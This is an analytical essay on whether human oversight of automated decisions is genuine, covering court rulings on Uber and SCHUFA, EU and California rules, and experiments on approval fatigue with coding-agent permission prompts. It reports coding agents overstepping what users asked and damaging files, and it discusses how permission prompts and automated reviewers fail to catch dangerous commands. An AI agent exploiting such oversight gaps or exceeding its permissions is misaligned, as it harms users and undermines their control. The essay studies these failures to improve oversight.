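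Because the reviewer needs all five, modest weaknesses add up. If the bank meets each need in 90% of cases and the failures are independent, it meets all five in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). In practice the failures probably overlap, since a desk with too little time tends to have too little training as well, so the true figure would lie between 59% and 90%.

The five questions don't cover attention very well. An officer may have 20 minutes per file and still lose focus if the work is dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this as a problem of job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy. Motivating work may make good intentions more likely, though it can't stop someone who has bad ones.

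### Mistaken assumptions about overseers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted the four conditions in 2025. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists common assumptions about human oversight, each with a case in which it proved wrong.

Human oversight assumes that operators have the means to override a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

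The EDPS also disputes the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as its example of unfitting intentions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without reviewing them properly.

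Robodebt is the most useful of these cases for testing the conditions, because the main thing missing was the will to protect claimants. In the Polish case, time, training, guidance and authority were all lacking, so it is hard to tell which mattered most or whether fixing it would have helped. The EDPS chose all the cases to illustrate failures, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often.

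The EDPS also reports a study by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with the power to correct a discriminatory decision may therefore leave it in place, particularly if she thinks her employer prefers it.

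The EDPS document's most practical recommendation is that when staff rely heavily on a tool that only advises, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and apply safeguards accordingly. At the hypothetical home insurer, the review committee could then no longer count on the claims handlers' checks when it approves the tool. It would have to ask what happens if the handlers simply confirm everything the tool recommends.

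Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call arrangements that would fail this test "fictional human oversight". In these arrangements, the reviewer appears to supervise but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. They say a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection, a list close to the five questions above. They want companies to set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, name someone responsible for the safety of the whole system, and decide in advance which failures will halt or reverse a release.

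Kasneci and Kasneci suggest several measures of whether a review is real, including the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, the rate of overrides and the average time per case. Some of these are easy to misread. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of nine files and an hour on the tenth averages just over six minutes, which looks respectable, so the bank would need to see the full spread of times. A target for overrides would be worse, since staff could meet it by overriding decisions at random. The article is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common fictional oversight is.

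### The Uber rulings and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent, generally with safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

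The word "solely" gives companies an obvious way to avoid the rule by putting a person somewhere in the process. EU guidelines try to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions.

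Uber replied that people had made the deactivation decisions. It said that when its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated, following internal protocols and using its own experience. Two employees had to agree before a deactivation. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account and, as the law firm De Clercq reports, found "meaningful human intervention".

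The process looked strong as described, with specialists, written rules and a check by a second person, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the team had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the drivers had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown that the manual investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, notes that this overturned the District Court's finding.

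The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal expected Uber to show that the procedure could change an outcome. The Court of Appeal didn't establish that the Kraków staff were careless, and they may well have examined some files closely. But the five questions suggest a problem that more care could not have fixed. A driver whose detour looks like fraud may have been avoiding a closed road. Two investigators who see only the route data can agree that it was fraud and both be wrong, because neither knows the road was closed.

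The ruling won the drivers information, but not their jobs back. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three of the four drivers. The court read the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic narrowly, as covering only solely automated decisions, so the status of the Kraków review was decisive. Metikoš criticises this reading because many people face decisions in which an algorithm plays a crucial part but a human has the last word. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which has granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to add a nominal reviewer, because a review that a court accepts removes the duty to explain the algorithm's logic.

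The other two cases concerned, among other things, how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver. The court treated these as automated decisions too. It ordered the companies to disclose the factors they used and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decisions. Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court held that protecting those secrets could not justify withholding everything.

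Uber was slow to comply. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, the fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, whereas people had at least been present in the 2023 case. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputes the finding and plans to appeal. The company says it never automated permanent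 deactivations, and it considers the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

In a collective action now before the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the courts' website. Uber could hardly have a person approve each of these decisions, so if the claim succeeds, the company may have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it pays drivers and allocates rides.

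### When the score comes from another company

Sometimes the reviewer works for one company and the software belongs to another. The EU Court of Justice considered this situation in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores, while the banks made the decisions.

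The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the law would have a gap. The bank could not explain the score because it didn't know the method, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it hadn't refused the loan.

In the electrician's case, a loan officer's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the agency's score outside Article 22. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application, which was enough for the EU court to treat the score as decisive. The outcome would be less clear if a bank followed the score in 80% of cases and could show that its officers had investigated each one.

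### The AI Act and California's rules

The GDPR applies when someone faces an automated decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build and run the system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most tools that score individuals' creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

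- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems, such as the electrician's bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

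Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power and knowledge fairly well but have little to do with intentions. They also describe the list in Article 14 as a loose collection that combines a specific demand for a stop button with a vague demand for understanding. The list mentions the system's output but not its input, which is the only source of the electrician's problem. A bank could therefore meet every item on the list and still hide his tax return from the loan officer.

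None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions define human involvement more directly. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties for that use. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse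 it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

An officer who sees only a score and a confirm button would fail this definition. If the bank has no one else involved, it must give customers notice, a right to information and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. (Many bank loans fall outside the California rules, because a federal privacy law already covers the data.)

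| | GDPR Article 22, with the EU guidelines | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All relevant data | System limits and output | Output and other relevant information |
| Competence | Yes | Yes, with training | Yes, for interpreting and using the output |
| Time | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from penalty | No mention | No mention | No mention |

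Even where a rule doesn't mention time, a court could treat six minutes for a 60-page file as proof that nobody analysed it. Protection from penalty is harder to infer from a rule that doesn't mention it. For companies such as Uber, the EU's Platform Work Directive explicitly protects staff who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

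### A qualified reviewer who always agrees

Suppose the bank does everything these rules ask. Its loan officer has 15 years of experience, sees every document, has 20 minutes per file and can override any recommendation without penalty. Over three months, she confirms all 500 refusals the software recommends. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a run of unchanged approvals can mean either a strong model or a ceremonial review. The same problem arises with VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

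How suspicious the bank should be depends on how often the software is wrong. Let e be the share of recommended refusals that are wrong, c the officer's catch rate and n the number of files. If she never overrides a correct refusal, then

probability of no overrides = (1 − ec)ⁿ

For 500 files, a careful officer who catches 90% of the errors compares with a careless one who catches 10% as follows:

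| Share of recommended refusals that are wrong | Careful officer never overrides | Careless officer never overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 95% |

If one refusal in 100 is wrong, a perfect record of agreement is about 56 times as likely from the careless officer as from the careful one. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it is 1.5 times as likely, so the record is hardly any evidence of carelessness. The bank needs an independent estimate of the software's errors to interpret her record, just as it does to interpret an approval rate.

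The type of file matters too. If all 500 applicants were below the legal age for a loan, we would expect total agreement, and her review adds almost nothing. If many of the files were borderline, total agreement is strange even when the software is excellent, because experienced lenders disagree with each other about such files. An officer who wrongly overrode 1% of sound refusals would have less than a 1% chance of reviewing 500 of them without overriding any.

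Seeded errors are the most direct test of whether her agreement is sound. The bank can also have her record a decision before she sees the recommendation, which the EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent. Suppose she judges 200 files this way and would refuse 176 of them. The software then recommends refusing all 200, and she confirms every one. The recommendation has changed her mind 24 times. The bank can give those 24 files to two senior colleagues who know neither her first view nor the software's. If they would refuse 23, she was right to listen to the software. If they would approve 15, she gave up 15 good decisions because a machine disagreed with her. (Experiments on this kind of deference suggest that it is common.)

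If the officer refuses 199 of the 200 before seeing any recommendation, she has at least reached those decisions independently. She and the software could still share a bias. A model trained on the bank's past decisions may reproduce its staff's distrust of irregular incomes, and the officer and the software would then both reject the electrician for the same bad reason. To test for this, the seeded files should include good applicants of the kind the bank has traditionally refused.

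The bank can also use ordinary records to check whether she opened the tax returns, asked for missing documents or telephoned applicants. The Amsterdam court looked for similar evidence and didn't find it. If she writes her reasons in her own words, the bank can see whether they ever include a fact that wasn't in the software's explanation. These signs are easy to collect, but they can't prove that she reviewed an application properly, since people can open a document without reading it.

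Her authority to override is also untested. She has never used it, so nobody knows whether an override would stand. The bank could ask her to override the decision on a test file, then check whether the refusal letter changes.

The bank can't easily learn how many of the 500 refused applicants would have repaid. It could estimate the software's error rate directly by lending to a small random sample of them and waiting to see who repays, but some of those loans would go bad. A bank that finds all of this too expensive can still follow the EDPS's presumption by treating the refusals as automated and deciding whether it would be willing to run the software with nobody checking it.

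## Repeated approval prompts and attention

A loan officer with 20 minutes per file can at least compare the documents. Someone using a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, often approves its actions in seconds, dozens of times a day, while trying to get something else done. Critics expect approval fatigue, meaning that people scrutinise requests less as they accumulate. Coding agents are well suited to testing this because they produce far more requests than a committee or a claims desk receives.

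### What a permission prompt shows

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent can usually read the code without permission because reading changes nothing. But to install a missing package, it has to stop and display the command it proposes to run. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and turn off future prompts for commands of that kind. The prompt may reappear when the agent edits a file, when it runs the test and when it deletes a folder of old results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worked roughly like this by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it requested approval before running commands or modifying files.

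A prompt usually shows the command but not what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The programmer could read the script first, but that might take ten minutes, and the prompt takes a second to dismiss. Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files that the paper examines, it finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involve both). Like other incident counts, these numbers don't give a failure rate.

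Prompts are also frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers each face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

### How often users say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it reported 97%. Neither figure shows how carefully users read the prompts, and the rate could have risen without users becoming less careful. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands in August, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same users and types of request.

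Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing certain commands. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

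The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the remaining prompts. One would expect users to refuse these more often than before, because the rules remove some of the routine requests and the bypass mode removes some of the least patient users. The approval rate rose anyway, which is mild evidence that users scrutinise prompts less, though a more reliable agent would also raise it.

Switching off the prompts is a deliberate choice rather than a lapse of attention. It can be sensible, for example when the agent works in an isolated copy of the project. But a user who does it because the prompts are tiresome has given up on approval as a safeguard, and the approval rate doesn't reflect that.

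### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In 2026 Anthropic ran a seeded test on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

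Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer, which is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

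| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than six. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

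Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. At the hypothetical home insurer, where the agent asks for five permissions per claim, a handler would reach 50 prompts after ten claims, a little over an hour into her day.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several of its plans. That is a bigger concern than sampling error, since the margin on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. It also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or auto mode in this experiment. Anthropic was more cautious in its March article. It reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions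 in which its agent had overstepped, and said that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The testers also had little reason to protect the code, since nothing in the test environment could come to harm. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might have refused more often on their own machines. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

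It also isn't entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", but the chart caption that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who can't interpret a shell command will approve a dangerous one however closely she reads it.

The decline from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between the early and late groups of testers as well as, or instead of, fatigue. Testers who click through every prompt will tend to reach the fiftieth sooner than those who read each command, so the late group could contain more careless people even if nobody's attention had changed. Randomly assigning when the dangerous prompt appeared would help, though testers who finished early would still be missing from the late group. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show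 the prompt or how many testers saw it at each stage.

Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for few of the misses. If the early refusal rate of 17% had held for all 1,053 testers, about 179 would have refused, compared with the actual 143, and some 870 dangerous commands would still have gone through. Most of the failure was already present near the start of the session, before 50 prompts could have worn anyone down, though some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work.

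Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, finds its general message convincing and thinks confirmation fatigue is real, but he points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.

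### Two smaller experiments

People did considerably better in two independent experiments, although neither was a replication. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip and some purchases. In one group, 34 people allowed or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

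In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, which showed only a short description of the next step, approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | 20 volunteers |
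| Bad requests | One per coding session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What they were doing | A coding task | Supervising an agent | Supervising an agent |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

The columns differ in many ways, so the gap has no single explanation. Both small experiments were too short to provide much evidence about fatigue, but they show that people miss a lot even without it.

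In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, for example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an attentive person could easily approve the request. When the screen also showed the user's original restriction and the source of the file's contents, volunteers approved only 24.2% of unsafe requests. They also approved slightly fewer harmless ones (85.8%, down from 91.7%). The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers often miss unsafe requests because they lack information, as well as because they are tired.

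Yan's results also vary greatly by action. Participants who judged every action approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but an unrequested public post about the user's travels only 21%. The post is easy to recognise as something the user may not want. In another group, a model handled some of the harmless actions, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the first group. Eight fewer prompts in an 11-minute session is a small change, but the result does not support the idea that cutting the number of requests is enough.

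### Habituation to warnings

Research on computer security offers better evidence that repetition itself reduces attention. Habituation means that people respond less to something as it keeps recurring. It is involuntary, so a person can intend to read each warning and still notice less of it every time.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure and fell further with later ones. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that the pattern held across a five-day working week. People's behaviour changes too. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) reported a three-week field experiment in which users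 heeded permission warnings much less often as the weeks passed.

Adherence fell much more slowly among participants whose warnings changed in appearance, and it was still high after three weeks. Learned trust in the software could explain the other group's decline, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both had the same reasons for trust. The field experiment is therefore stronger evidence of habituation than anything yet available on coding agents.

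The effect can also spread from one type of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who are used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different response, reduces the problem. A coding agent that uses the same approval box for running a test and deleting a database makes this kind of error more likely. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command appeared in a box the testers already knew.

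### Rare targets

A second body of research concerns people who search for something that is rarely there, such as a tumour on a breast scan or a weapon in a suitcase. When targets become rare, searchers miss a larger share of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which cutting the proportion of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

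One reason people miss rare targets is habit. A person who nearly always answers "nothing here" gets faster at giving that answer, and may give it before finishing the search. Another reason is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rare targets to this cause.

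These studies are a better guide to permission prompts than the classic research on vigilance, in which people watch for a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays on the display until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen until the programmer responds, so they can't miss it by looking away for a moment. The comparison is limited because a command's danger may lie in a script that the prompt doesn't show, whereas a gun is visible in an X-ray image.

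If repetition alone makes people miss threats, a redesigned warning should help even when threats stay rare. But if rarity is the cause, people should miss more threats whenever threats are scarce, however the warning looks. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits both explanations, because after 50 harmless prompts a tester has seen the same box 50 times and has also learned that dangerous commands are rare. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the number of prompts the same and vary how many are dangerous. The better results in the two smaller experiments also fit the rarity explanation, since 39% and 50% of their requests were bad.

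The effect of rarity is hard to reduce. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also produced more false alarms. Telling a programmer to take her time over each prompt may therefore help less than one would hope.

### Interrupted work

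Unlike an airport screener, whose only job is to look for threats, a programmer using a coding agent is also trying to finish a piece of software, and each approval prompt interrupts her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role as one of the main obstacles to overseeing agents, because users have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goals.

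Hospital staff face something similar when their software displays alerts about drugs or overdue tests. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. They had opened the chart to do something else. This can happen the first time someone sees an alert, and even when alerts are often right. Interruption could therefore explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, since they had a coding task to do. In both smaller experiments, supervising the agent was the whole task. No study here varied the interruption alone, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

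Dismissing an alert is often the right decision. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, about 5.5 million of them (roughly one in ten) inappropriately. These inappropriate dismissals led to approximately 196,600 cases of harm. The paper gives three reasons for excessive dismissal: irrelevant alerts, fatigue and habit. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) further distinguish fatigue caused by too much work from desensitisation to repeated alerts. A count of dismissed prompts doesn't show whether the dismissals were appropriate or what caused them.

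### What developers report and how they review code

Developers describe their own attention as uneven. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which is consistent with habituation but could also reflect growing trust. However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People who work this way would catch some dangerous commands despite fatigue. But these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers approved clearly dangerous commands far more often than such answers would suggest.

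Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, at 70% compared with 43% of the others. This association remained after the team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

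The best evidence of what happens over months comes from code review, where someone normally checks a proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The researchers divided each reviewer's history into ten stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

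In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Smaller changes don't explain the rise either, because the agents' pull requests stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, because reviewers who had merely gained confidence would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly.

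The drop in comments may not mean that reviewers paid less attention. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Even at the last stage, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests outright.

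### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they have not generally lost the ability to say no.

A plan is easier to judge than a command. It describes in words what the agent will do, it arrives when the user is already thinking about the task, and it concerns what she wants, which she knows well. A prompt to run one command interrupts the work and often requires technical knowledge to interpret. For these reasons, we would expect users to scrutinise plans more closely than commands. We would also expect this because dangerous commands are rarer than plans that need changes.

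But the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans. A programmer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong database hasn't necessarily checked whether any of its steps could destroy data. Developers also often step in while an agent is working for reasons other than safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

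Wu and colleagues also cite usage records from Claude Code in which experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and they may pay more attention to the work as a whole than someone who clicks "allow" 100 times. Interrupting can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

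## Deference to machine recommendations and loss of skill

Shorter queues and fewer interruptions would help reviewers whose attention has faded, but critics also expect attentive reviewers to make mistakes. They argue that people accept a machine's recommendation even when they can see contrary evidence, and that over the years they lose the skill needed to contradict it.

### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

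Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. A claims handler makes an error of commission if she confirms a mistaken rejection because the software recommended it, and an error of omission if she pays a forged invoice because the software did not flag it.

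Anchoring means that the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it. A colleague's guess that a roof repair should cost £4,000 can have this effect, just as a machine's estimate can. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to advice in general.

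Trusting a machine is also often reasonable. Suppose a bank's software is right about 95% of loan applications, a loan officer working alone is right about 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 18.5% of applications, and the software will be right in 77% of those disagreements. If the officer knows nothing else about a file, she should follow the software. She would then be right 95% of the time but would catch none of the software's errors. A reviewer can therefore act rationally and still be useless as a safeguard. Automation bias begins when she does know something else, such as the income on the applicant's tax return, and follows the software anyway.

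Frequent agreement with a tool, such as the loan officer's 500 confirmed refusals, doesn't prove automation bias. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but officers would also have agreed often with a good tool.

### Experiments with wrong or biased advice

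Researchers can get around this problem by deciding in advance when the advice will be wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

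Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised accuracy on the other scans. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it.

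The fake mammography product was also wrong unusually often, and people may defer less to a poor tool than to a good one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment that points that way, in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The largest hiring experiment comes from the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people a job description and five résumés at a time, with four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all four about equally qualified, while the fifth was unqualified. A simulated AI recommended candidates with varying degrees of racial bias. Because participants had to choose three people, most had to pick more candidates from one group than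 the other.

| What the simulated AI recommended | Chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| No recommendation | 49.3% | 41.4% |
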